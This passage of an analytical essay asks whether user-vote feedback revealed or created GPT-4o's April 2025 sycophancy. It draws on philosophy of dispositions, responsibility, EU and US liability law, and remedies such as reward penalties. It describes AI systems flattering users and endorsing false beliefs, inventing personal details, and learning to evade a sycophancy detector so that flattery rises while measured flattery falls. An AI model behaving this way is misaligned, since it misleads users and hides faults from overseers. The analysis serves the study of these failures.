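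OpenAI's main explanation was that the update weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been holding flattery in check. On this account, something was already pushing the model towards flattery, so flattery could grow even if no one had started rewarding it.

We can't tell from the final rate of flattery whether the votes or the weaker primary reward raised it more. Suppose the assistant flatters in 2% of its answers before an update. If weakening the primary reward multiplies the odds of flattery by 10 and the votes multiply them by 2, the assistant ends at 29%. It also ends at 29% if the weakening multiplies the odds by 2 and the votes by 10. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by training two more versions, each with only one of the changes. In the first case, the version with the weaker primary reward would flatter in 17% of its answers and the version with the votes in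 4%. In the second case, these figures would be reversed.

It may be impossible to add the votes without weakening the primary signal. If the weights on the rewards must add up to a fixed total, any weight given to the votes has to come from the other rewards. OpenAI has not published the weights or explained what its primary signal measured.

### Was the earlier model hiding a tendency to flatter?

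Philosophers have long debated when an object has a disposition that it doesn't show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with a simple view, which Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all held. On this view, a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

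The simple view has trouble with fragile objects that are packed so they won't break. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of the Colors*, imagines a fragile glass cup with a support inside it. The support prevents the deformation that normally comes before shattering, so the cup would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile. Johnston calls this masking. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, similarly points out that someone who has taken an antidote may survive a fatal dose of poison, even though the poison itself has not changed.

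OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night worked like the support in the cup. It reduced the flattery without changing the network's weights, and removing the new instructions would presumably have brought the flattery back. Anyone who tested the model only with those instructions in place would have underestimated its tendency to flatter.

A reward affects a model only during training, and the finished chatbot answers users without it, so the primary reward is a poor fit for the mask comparison that "holding sycophancy in check" also suggests. A closer comparison is annealing, which Lewis (1997) mentions in *Finkish Dispositions*. Glassblowers anneal a new joint by heat-treating it to make it less fragile. The treatment changes the glass, so the joint isn't hiding its old fragility. If the primary reward worked like this, the March model was simply less inclined to flatter than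 the April one. The reward had been restraining OpenAI's training process, which produced a more flattering model once the reward lost influence.

Training could instead have left the tendency in the network and added something that suppressed it. Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can mask its own disposition. Johnston's definition requires the mask to be outside the object. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, discuss people who are supposedly disposed to follow a rule but sometimes break it. They argue that we can't say such people have a straightforward disposition masked by their other dispositions, because some of the interfering dispositions are part of the person and more or less permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several philosophers who think some dispositions can have internal interferers.

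One of Bird's examples shows why the question is hard. A man who is quick to anger believes that anger is a sin, so he restrains himself whenever someone provokes him. Bird suggests that the man remains irascible, even though the restraint comes from him. If he instead took a fast-acting drug that made him placid, he would stop being irascible for a time. We don't know which of these cases the March model resembled. Experiments on its internal activity might show whether a tendency to flatter was still there, but OpenAI's two statements don't describe any such experiments.

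### A wire that becomes live when touched

The philosopher C. B. Martin found another problem with the simple view. He imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. The device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would carry a current if a conductor touched it, so according to the simple view it is already live, even though it is dead until the device acts.

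The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. Lewis points out that this is no stranger than a fast circuit breaker. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives an everyday example: someone douses a flammable object with water before it can catch fire. The object was flammable until it got wet, even though it would never have burned.

The dead wire resembles the hypothetical recipe assistant that began to invent children after its company trained it on users' votes. On the day of release, it was already true that a year of use and training would lead the assistant to make these claims. By the simple view, then, the assistant was disposed to make them from the start, and deployment only revealed this. The same reasoning would count every failure that feedback produces as revealed rather than created, because each is something the model would do if the company released it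 and trained it on feedback.

Lewis fixed the definition by adding a condition. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond in some way if it has an internal property that would help cause the response, provided the thing kept that property long enough. The dead wire fails this test because it would carry a current only after the device had changed it. The recipe assistant also fails, because no amount of ordinary use would lead it to mention children if its weights stayed as they were at release.

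The freeze test applies much the same condition to a language model by keeping its weights fixed. (Feedback takes weeks or months to change a model, while Martin's device acts at once, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

Lewis's condition doesn't solve the problem of masks. The packed cup keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. A frozen model may likewise keep its weights while its instructions prevent it from flattering anyone, so a tester has to vary the instructions as well.

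It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and attribute a tendency to something that lacks it. Johnston imagines a gold chalice that is not fragile but would shatter if dropped, because an angel has decided to shatter it. Similarly, a system prompt with instructions to praise users can make a candid model flatter them. The product then has a tendency to flatter because it includes those instructions, even though the network has no particular tendency to do so. The same question arises with memory, which OpenAI found made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. A claim about what "ChatGPT" was disposed to do in April therefore has to specify whether the name refers to the network alone or to the network with its instructions and memory.

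### Disposed to become a flatterer

Even if the recipe assistant was not disposed to invent children at release, it was presumably disposed to become an assistant that would. An iron nail won't pick up pins until someone strokes it with a magnet, but it already differs from a brass nail, which won't pick them up even after the same treatment. The iron nail has what the twentieth-century British philosopher C. D. Broad called a higher-order disposition, a disposition to acquire another disposition.

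Almost every chatbot has higher-order dispositions of this kind. Depending on the reward, preference training can make a model more flattering, blunter or more likely to mention goblins. The hypothetical assistant flattered more under one reward and less under its opposite, so before training it was disposed to become both a flatterer and more candid, depending on the reward. We can't infer from either disposition how, on the day of release, it treated someone who showed it a poem.

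A model's disposition to become a flatterer is not enough to show that training revealed its flattery. By that standard, a company could excuse any fault its training produced by saying the model was already disposed to develop it, and critics could accuse a harmless model of having every fault that some future training might give it.

Higher-order dispositions are more informative when models differ in them. The same votes would add far more flattery to an assistant that starts at 2% than to one that starts at 0.1%. The first is more vulnerable to those votes, and its company could discover this before release by training a copy on them. In that sense, deployment may reveal how the released model responds to a reward, but users see the extra flattery only because the company applies that reward.

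### More fragile and less fragile

Dispositions also come in degrees. A wine glass is more fragile than a tumbler, though both will break if they fall far enough. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, define a disposition by the proportion of cases in which the response would occur. On this view, the wine glass is more fragile because it would break in more of the cases where someone strikes it. Context determines how large the proportion must be for something to count as fragile. A removal company might call both glasses fragile, while the owner of a rowdy bar might use the word only for the wine glass.

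Barbara Vetter makes a similar proposal but doesn't tie a disposition to a particular trigger. On her view, a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough share of the relevant cases. On either account, the hypothetical assistant is slightly disposed to flatter at 2% and much more strongly disposed at 29%. Feedback has strengthened the disposition, and how strong it must be before we should call the assistant a flatterer depends on the context.

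The main difficulty is counting the cases. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, and philosophers have no agreed method of comparing their numbers or deciding which should count for more. Testers can sample a chatbot's answers, but the rate they find depends on the mix of prompts. The March version of GPT-4o therefore had no single rate of sycophancy, and OpenAI would have needed to describe the prompts alongside any rate it published.

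### Choosing a label

Developers could keep the two labels and set a threshold between them. Li and Liu do something close to this, separating elicitation from creation by whether a model can produce a behaviour within a limited budget. They were writing about post-training in general, so applying their division to failures after release is a reconstruction. Almost any reasonable threshold would settle the clear cases, counting the pharmacy assistant's wrong doses as revealed and the recipe assistant's children as created.

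A threshold works badly for starting rates close to it. If the threshold were one answer in 1,000, flattery that grew to 29% would count as revealed if it started at 0.11% but created if it started at 0.09%, a difference users could hardly notice. A model that stayed at 2% would also get the same label as one that rose from 2% to 89%, although their users would have very different experiences.

Adding amplification as a third label solves that last problem. Shapira and colleagues separate amplifying a bias from creating one, and Gupta and colleagues describe some of their results as amplification. Neither group proposes a three-way division of failures after release, so this position is also a reconstruction. It still needs a threshold to separate a weak tendency from an absent one. The label also doesn't identify the cause, since the April update amplified GPT-4o's flattery whether the votes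 encouraged it or the primary reward stopped discouraging it.

A third option is to drop the labels and report how much the tendency changed. Manley, Wasserman and Vetter provide the philosophical basis for this, but they were not writing about language models, so applying their work here is again a reconstruction. This option avoids drawing a sharp line but still requires choosing a measure. A rise from 0.1% to 2% and a rise from 2% to 29% both multiply the odds by about 20, but the first is an increase of 1.9 percentage points and the second an increase of 27. The change in odds is the better guide to how strongly training favoured flattery, while the change in percentage points shows how many more answers were affected. Publishing the rates before and after training would let readers calculate either figure.

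A scale is less useful when training combines existing parts into something new. The travel assistant's sales technique had a rate close to zero before training, but that rate doesn't show that the technique's parts, the memory and the compliments, already existed.

The remaining option is to keep the labels but always state the behaviour, the baseline and the test. This too is a reconstruction, although Shapira and colleagues already tie their measure to a baseline, and Li and Liu tie theirs to a sampling budget. For GPT-4o's flattery, the choice of baseline makes a large difference:

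| Baseline | What separates it from the April model | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o at launch in May 2024 | All the training since then | Unknown, because OpenAI published no comparable rates |
| The version before the April update | The vote reward and the other changes in the update | Flattery probably existed already and became stronger |
| A version with the same update but no vote reward | The vote reward and any weight it took from other rewards | The votes probably added to the flattery, by an unknown amount |
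| The April model itself, frozen at release | No further training | Wider use revealed the flattery |

In the last row, the model that people complained about on Sunday was the same one that OpenAI had finished releasing on Friday. The update had already made its flattery worse by then, but the company's tests had failed to measure it. Users' earlier votes had helped to train the model, and their reactions that weekend, once it was in wider use, exposed what the training had done.

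Of the four options, stating the baseline is the most useful, especially if the company also publishes the rates before and after. People can still pick whichever baseline suits them, so the question should determine the choice. To find out why testing missed the flattery, we need to examine the model that OpenAI tested, but to find out what the votes did, we need a version trained without them. Anyone who says that deployment revealed a failure should identify the version that already had it, and anyone who says that feedback created one should identify the version that did not.

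## Who is responsible when feedback strengthens a tendency that was already there?

Comparing two versions of a model shows what changed between them, but anyone harmed by the flattery will also want to know who is responsible for the change. One tempting approach is to divide the failure between the original tendency and the feedback, and hold whoever supplied each part responsible for that share.

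### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would make no sense. Lewontin, a geneticist, was writing about genes and environment, and argued that when causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can say how much of it each cause produced.

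A model's starting tendency and its feedback interact in this way because the reweighting formula multiplies one by the other. In the table, the same feedback multiplies the odds of flattery by 20 in each of four hypothetical assistants.

| Flattery before feedback | Flattery after feedback | Percentage points added | Share of flattering answers in excess of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 | 95% |
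| 2% | 29% | 27 | 93% |
| 20% | 83% | 63 | 76% |
| 50% | 95% | 45 | 48% |

Feedback's share of the total flattery depends on the assistant's starting rate. Feedback adds 27 percentage points to the assistant that starts at 2% and 63 points to the one that starts at 20%. The second increase is larger, but it makes up a smaller proportion of that assistant's total.

The result also depends on the order in which we count the causes. Suppose assistants like this one normally flatter in 0.1% of answers, but careless fine-tuning multiplied the odds by 20 and brought this one to 2%. Feedback then multiplied the odds by about 20 again, bringing it to 29%. In that order, fine-tuning added about 2 points and feedback added 27. If feedback had come first, the two contributions would be swapped. Averaging the two orders assigns half of the increase to each cause, which may be a fair way to share costs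 but is only a convention.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by asking instead how much of the variation in a population comes from differences in genes and how much from differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments the population happens to contain. The same is true of chatbots. If ten assistants all start at 2% and only five of them learn from votes, feedback explains all the variation among them. If all ten learn from the same votes but start at different rates, the starting rates explain all of it. Even in the second group, the company could have prevented much of the flattery by not training on the votes.

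Lewontin thought the "nature versus nurture" debate came from confusing the task of deciding which of two alternative causes was at work with that of analysing causes that worked together. People who ask whether a failure was revealed or created can make the same mistake. The question suits the pharmacy assistant, which got doses in stones wrong from the start, and the recipe assistant, which learned to invent children. But for the assistant whose rate rose from 2% to 29%, the increase required both a starting tendency and a reward for it.

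### Why log-odds don't settle it

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the feedback adds 3.0 to the log-odds whatever the starting rate. Lewontin accepted that an analysis of variation can work when effects add up, and this looks like such a case.

But to turn these additions into shares, we have to decide where to start counting. Zero on this scale means a 50% rate, so an assistant at 2% starts at −3.9 and feedback brings it to −0.9. Splitting that negative total into a negative part and a positive part doesn't give meaningful shares. We could instead count from the rate of some normal model, but the shares then depend on which model we call normal, and the mathematics doesn't settle that. If a normal model flatters in 0.1% of answers, the tendency and the feedback each contributed about 3.0, or half. If a normal model does so once in a million answers, the tendency contributed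 9.9 and the feedback's share falls to 23%.

Equal steps on the scale can also cause very unequal harm, as the percentage points in the table show. The addition is constant only if flattery earns the same extra reward in each case, which isn't guaranteed with a real network and real users.

Some writers nonetheless look to causal contribution as a guide to responsibility. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility on partial causal contribution. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* considers whether courts could apportion legal responsibility by comparing causes. It begins with the several things people mean when they call one cause more important than another. For the assistants in the table, "more important" could mean adding more percentage points or accounting for a larger proportion of the flattery, and the two measures give different answers.

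Even if everyone agreed on the shares, the shares would measure causation, not fault. If a wall falls because one man used bad cement, the man who laid every brick properly is not to blame, though he did much of the building. People can also be responsible for harm they didn't actively cause. A lifeguard who wanders off may be responsible for a drowning even though he pushed no one under the water. The GPT-4o update was somewhat similar by OpenAI's main explanation, which is that the changes weakened a reward that had been restraining flattery.

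### What each party could have known and controlled

Blame usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with reasonable effort. Those who might be responsible here are the developer, the paid raters who compare answers, the users who vote, and whoever supplied the training data. What we can expect of each depends on whether feedback revealed the failure or created it.

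If deployment revealed the failure, the obvious complaint is that the developer didn't test enough. The pharmacy assistant's developer could have tested weights in stones in an afternoon, and should have known that some customers would use them. The complaint is weaker for a fault that shows up once in ten million answers, although Jones and colleagues' forecasts suggest that developers can estimate some rare risks in advance. Customers who gave their weight in stones did nothing wrong. Raters saw only the answers the developer showed them, and a supplier of general text could hardly have foreseen a dosing error. A supplier would be more to blame if it knew its data contained conversations full of undeserved praise and sold them as examples of good advice. A developer that found the fault and released the model anyway can't excuse itself by saying the fault came from pretraining.

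If feedback created the failure, the choice of signal matters more. The recipe assistant's developer chose to reward thumbs-up votes and decided how much weight to give them and how far training could move the model. A user who approves of "I love this dish" is judging one answer and can't know what a reward model will learn from thousands of similar votes. Users' heart reactions together helped teach Meta's chatbot to say goodbye too often, but no single user could have foreseen or prevented that. Paid raters have more time and written instructions, so they bear some responsibility for careless choices, but the developer still writes the instructions, checks the work and decides what to do with the results.

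Blame doesn't usually require someone to foresee the exact form that harm takes. Few developers would have predicted an assistant with imaginary children, but the general danger of training on approval was well known before April 2025. Sharma and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. OpenAI's own Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of its release process.

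It was perhaps harder to foresee how much harm flattery could do. OpenAI says the safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. It accepts that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which puts the responsibility on the company rather than the people who voted.

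To foresee an amplified failure, the developer needs to know both that the model sometimes flatters and that the reward favours flattery. Either fact can look too minor to worry about. A tester might accept a 2% rate of flattery, and an engineer might ignore a 58% preference for agreeable answers, but under strong optimization they combine to produce an assistant that flatters in 29% of its answers. A company that knows both facts can calculate the risk, or train a copy of the model on the votes and test it.

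One company may also sell a model that another then trains on votes from its own customers. The first company can publish how often its model flatters, but it doesn't know what the second will reward. The second can test the model before and after training, so it has the better chance of catching the combined effect of the existing tendency and the feedback. That is a good reason to hold the second company mainly responsible, whatever share of the flattery the feedback caused.

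### From users' preferences to developers' data

Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy in three open models was in place before preference training, and they think this should change who gets the blame. They write that blaming preference training tends to cast users' preferences, rather than developers' decisions, as the source of sycophancy. If sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the developers who selected the data for those stages bear more of the responsibility. They add that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement sycophancy brings, while users are the most likely to be harmed by it.

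The argument is right that developers are responsible for their data, but it understates their responsibility for preference training. Developers choose to train on preferences, recruit the raters or decide to use votes, select the answers to compare, and set how strongly to optimize. Often the preferences don't come from humans. Much of OLMo 3's preference data, for example, relied on AI judges and teacher models. Even if preference training turned out to cause most sycophancy, the developer would still have made the important decisions.

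A developer who chose the data may not have been able to see what was wrong with it. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the fine-tuning data sets that scored highest for sycophancy tended to involve personas, and contained subjective material, named people, and cheerful words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". A reviewer could reasonably have approved such examples as friendly. The OLMo 3 developers had even less warning, because their preference data trained the model to back down without containing examples of backing down. Now that Blank and colleagues have published this result, a developer who uses one model to teach another has less excuse for not testing the teacher.

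Yang and colleagues' findings also can't show who was to blame for the GPT-4o update, because none of their three models was trained on votes from a product's users.

### Taking the victim as found

Anglo-American law has long held wrongdoers responsible for the full injury they cause, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Suppose a careless driver hits a pedestrian hard enough to bruise most people, but this pedestrian has a very thin skull and suffers a fracture. The driver has to pay for the fracture, even though nobody could have known about the skull.

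Under the thin-skull rule, a driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian must pay for the full injury, even if the pedestrian's skull was unusually thin. If we treat a latent tendency as the thin skull and feedback as the knock, a developer that carelessly trains on votes can't excuse the result by saying that its model turned out to be unusually prone to flattery. But the rule only concerns how much a wrongdoer must pay. The pedestrian first has to show that the driver did something wrong, and the carelessness of the training would likewise have to be shown separately.

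The developer is in a worse position than the driver in a thin-skull case, because the tendency to flatter is in its own product, not in the victim. A developer can also test its model for that tendency before training it on votes, whereas a driver can't check pedestrians for thin skulls. If another company supplied the model, the weakness belongs to neither the developer nor the user, and the case looks more like an accident with two possible wrongdoers.

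Courts also commonly limit what a wrongdoer pays when the victim was already ill or injured. Someone who worsens a back injury pays only for the worsening. Similarly, in the comparison with a frozen model, feedback accounts only for the flattery above the old rate.

This is hard to apply to one person who received one harmful answer, because nothing in the answer shows whether the frozen model would have given it too. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not. If feedback raised an assistant's rate of flattering answers from 2% to 29%, the simplest calculation attributes 93% of those answers to feedback, which easily meets that standard. If equally strong feedback raised the rate from 50% to 95%, the figure is 48%, which narrowly fails. This calculation assumes that feedback only added flattering answers and didn't remove any. Huang and Cai found that preference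 training can change which conversations contain flattery, so feedback may be responsible for more of the answers than the calculation shows.

The rule applies directly to users. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If a court found that OpenAI had wronged him, the company could not ordinarily reduce what it owed by arguing that a healthier person would have been harmed less. He would still have to prove that the chatbot, and not his illness alone, caused the injury.

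### Products that go on learning

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. The directive treats software as a product, and its non-binding recitals say that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health, but someone who only lost money after bad advice can't claim under the directive.

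A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court deciding this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to one European Union recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The recipe assistant's developer could therefore not avoid liability simply by saying that it never expected the children.

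The directive's defence for defects that arise after sale makes sense for a product such as a ladder, because the maker can't control what happens to it once a customer has it. The defence doesn't cover software that the manufacturer still controls, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and keeps retraining it has that ability, so it gains little by arguing that feedback created a defect after release. If it argues that the defect was there all along, it admits that it sold a defective product.

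The origin of the failure could still matter to another defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Under the recitals, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company knew. With so much published research on sycophancy, this defence looks weak for ordinary flattery. It might be stronger for a new behaviour that training assembled from harmless parts, such as the travel assistant's habit of praising past trips just before suggesting an expensive hotel. Member states may restrict or remove the defence.

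Under the directive, an injured person can largely claim compensation without anyone first dividing the failure into shares. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the person can recover all of it from either one, and the companies can then settle their contributions under national law. A third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, so a chatbot company could not pay less because other users' votes contributed to the failure. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, but it would be odd to treat pressing thumbs-up on a pleasant answer as fault.

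Separate companies can still disagree about where the defect lies. The maker of a component has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer itself, but it isn't liable if the defect concerns a part it didn't affect. That exception works well when a business replaces a car's seats and the original brakes are defective, but it's much harder to apply to a language model, because training on votes can change the weights that produce every answer.

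Access to evidence, such as the old checkpoint and the votes, may be the largest practical advantage for claimants. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the directive allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must compile for the purpose. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. It is less clear whether a court could require a company to train a control model without the votes, since that goes well beyond compiling existing records.

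Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The old directive continues to govern products sold before that date, so products launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither law. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff to 8 December. Member states have until 9 December to bring the new directive into national law.

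Older chatbots may come under the new rules too. According to the recitals, if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as newly on the market from that moment. Where safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. A jump in flattery from 2% to 29% plausibly increases the danger. A company might answer that its chatbot's purpose and type have not changed and that it had mentioned flattery in its risk assessment. Courts have not yet decided how this applies to a model that changes a little with every update.

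### The American lawsuits

In the United States, people and states have sued OpenAI under several kinds of law at once. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, brought one early case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Strict liability concerns the product's condition, and negligence concerns the company's conduct. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that, for strict liability, the family argues ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

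In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that they would proceed together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design" would affect people's mental health. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the motion that led to the order concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, but warns that a motion is a partisan document. The order did not decide whether any of the allegations were true.

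These plaintiffs can argue that the failure was both revealed and created, because an amplified failure can be both. The complaint about testing fits a fault that was already in the released model, and the complaint about design fits one that the company's choices produced. To prove negligence, the plaintiffs will need evidence of what OpenAI knew and when, so its discussions of sycophancy before the April 2025 update could matter a good deal.

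A separate case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case because of similar proceedings in a state court. On 13 April 2026, the judge refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue. The ruling let the suit continue but did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

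More suits followed on 14 October 2026, when eight states sued (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia). Bernard and Hendrix report that the states filed separately but coordinated and shared lawyers, and that Florida had brought a similar case in June. Private plaintiffs filed four suits in San Francisco the same day. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, says its new cases involve the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health. The claims in all of these suits remain allegations.

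A court could decide the states' main charge, about claims of safety, without deciding when the sycophancy began. The allegation of manipulation depends more on the history. Evidence that the company rewarded agreement because it kept people talking would support the states. If the evidence showed instead that the company tried to reward helpfulness and misread the votes, that would suggest carelessness more than manipulation.

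OpenAI has disputed foreseeability in at least one other case, over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That suit alleges encouragement of violence and does not depend on a claim of flattery. OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that it could not foresee sycophancy, which its own rules discouraged, though it could still say that it did not foresee a particular death.

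The dates of a person's conversations may matter as well. Someone harmed before 24 April 2025 can't blame the update that began that day, but could still argue that the earlier version was defective. For someone who used ChatGPT that weekend, OpenAI could run the same conversations through the updated version and the previous one, which it restored the following week, and compare the results.

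## Which remedies fit each explanation?

A court can make a company pay for the harm a flattering chatbot causes, but that doesn't change the chatbot. To change it, the company can revise its tests, its training data, its rewards or the instructions it gives the finished model. Which of these will help depends on where the flattery came from.

### Faults that were there at release

The pharmacy assistant got doses wrong when customers gave their weight in stones. Its developer can easily address this by adding such questions to the tests and worked examples to the SFT data. Changing how the developer uses customers' votes wouldn't help, because the votes didn't cause the mistake.

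Wider testing is less reliable against flattery, because many people like being flattered. Before the GPT-4o update, users in OpenAI's A/B tests preferred the new version, and a trial ten times as large would probably have shown the same preference. The tests did not measure flattery. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said testers' impressions could be enough to block one even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch in an optional "alpha" phase. Volunteers would probably notice a mistake like the one about stones, but they are less likely to complain about too much praise.

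Yang and colleagues want developers to start preventing sycophancy earlier, when they choose data for pretraining and SFT. Their results support this for advice, where the three models they tested flattered users nearly as much after SFT as at the end of training. But they did not retrain a model without the data sets that scored highest for sycophancy, so we don't know how much flattery that would prevent. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs from OLMo 3's preference data did little to stop the model backing down. Developers can also add good examples. Wei and colleagues reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion of it.

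### Faults that feedback produced

If the recipe assistant's developer stopped rewarding it for thumbs-up votes, the assistant would probably keep mentioning its children. The habit is already in its weights, and the next round of training starts from those weights and penalizes moving away from them. To remove the habit, the developer also has to go back to a checkpoint from before the votes or train against the habit directly.

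Dropping the votes would also discard useful warnings about bad answers, so a company might prefer to keep them but give them less weight. In the trial of Meta's chatbot, though, lowering the weight on users' hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 still left more than 60% of the increase in goodbyes.

Feedback can also do damage by weakening the influence of a better reward, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. In the earlier example where the weaker primary reward caused most of the damage, removing the votes would reduce flattery only from 29% to 17%, while restoring the primary reward and keeping the votes would reduce it to 4%.

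### Tendencies that feedback strengthened

For the assistant whose flattery rate rises from 2% to 29%, the developer can change either the starting tendency or the reward. If better SFT data cuts the starting rate to 0.1%, the same feedback raises it to only 2%. If the developer instead removes flattery's advantage from the reward, the rate stays at 2%.

The two remedies work equally well for one round of training. If the company then trains on the same votes again, the assistant with the better data goes from 2% to 29%, while the one with the corrected reward stays at 2%. Reducing the starting tendency therefore only delays the failure, and the company has to change the reward if it plans to keep training on it.

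A developer can also lower the optimization pressure. Halving β reduces the factor of 20 to about 4.5, so flattery ends at 8% instead of 29%. But this also weakens everything else the reward trains, including accuracy.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective correction, which leaves the reward alone except where the user is wrong and the answer agrees:

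corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed or implied, and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty, λ, is

λ = ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β

where m₁ and m₀ are, as before, the average reward weights of flattering and other answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training would not increase flattery anyway, and λ is zero.

In the running example, m₁ is 20 and m₀ is 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so λ is 3.0 at β = 1 and 0.3 at β = 10. Subtracting λ divides the weight of every flattering answer by 20, which exactly cancels the advantage the reward gave flattery. The odds of flattery stay at 2 to 98, a rate of 2%.

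The rate doesn't fall to zero because Shapira and colleagues require only that training not raise it. Many models meet that requirement, including the model as it was before training. They prove that their penalty gives the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced. The penalty is the same for every flattering answer to a given prompt, so training still prefers the clearer of two flattering answers or two candid ones.

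The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's rate of flattery. That works well for an assistant that starts at 2%, but on Yang and colleagues' advice test the models already scored between 74% and 84% after SFT, and the penalty would leave that flattery in place. A developer could make the penalty larger. Doubling it in the running example would reduce flattery to 0.1%, but would also move the model further from what the reward would otherwise have taught.

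Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate steady. Flattery can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Suppose half of the prompts are poems and half are tax questions, flattery starts at 2% on both, and the reward favours it 20-fold on poems but not at all on tax questions. A single penalty that keeps the average at 2% leaves flattery at 0.2% on tax questions and 3.8% on poems, nearly twice the original rate.

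To apply the penalty, the developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement and has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. The detector could be another language model that judges each answer, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, or comes through in which points an answer mentions, and that training may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

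Even a fairly good detector could fail badly. Suppose it misses one in ten flattering answers, perhaps those that flatter by leaving out bad news. The penalty cancels the advantage of the nine it catches, but the missed ones still gain 20-fold in each round of training. Flattery rises from 2% of answers to 5.6% after one round and 45% after two. Over the same two rounds, the flattery it detects falls from 1.8% of answers to 1.0%, so a developer who relied on the detector would think the penalty was working.

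Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so its benefit is unmeasured. They point out that *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* had already reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal during best-of-N selection. They leave open how much of the benefit of preference training would survive a minimal penalty compared with a cruder one.

### Removing a tendency or hiding it

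A developer has removed a tendency if the model no longer shows it in the conditions that used to bring it out. If the tendency has disappeared only from one place, such as a detector's reports or chats with a particular system prompt, the developer may have hidden it.

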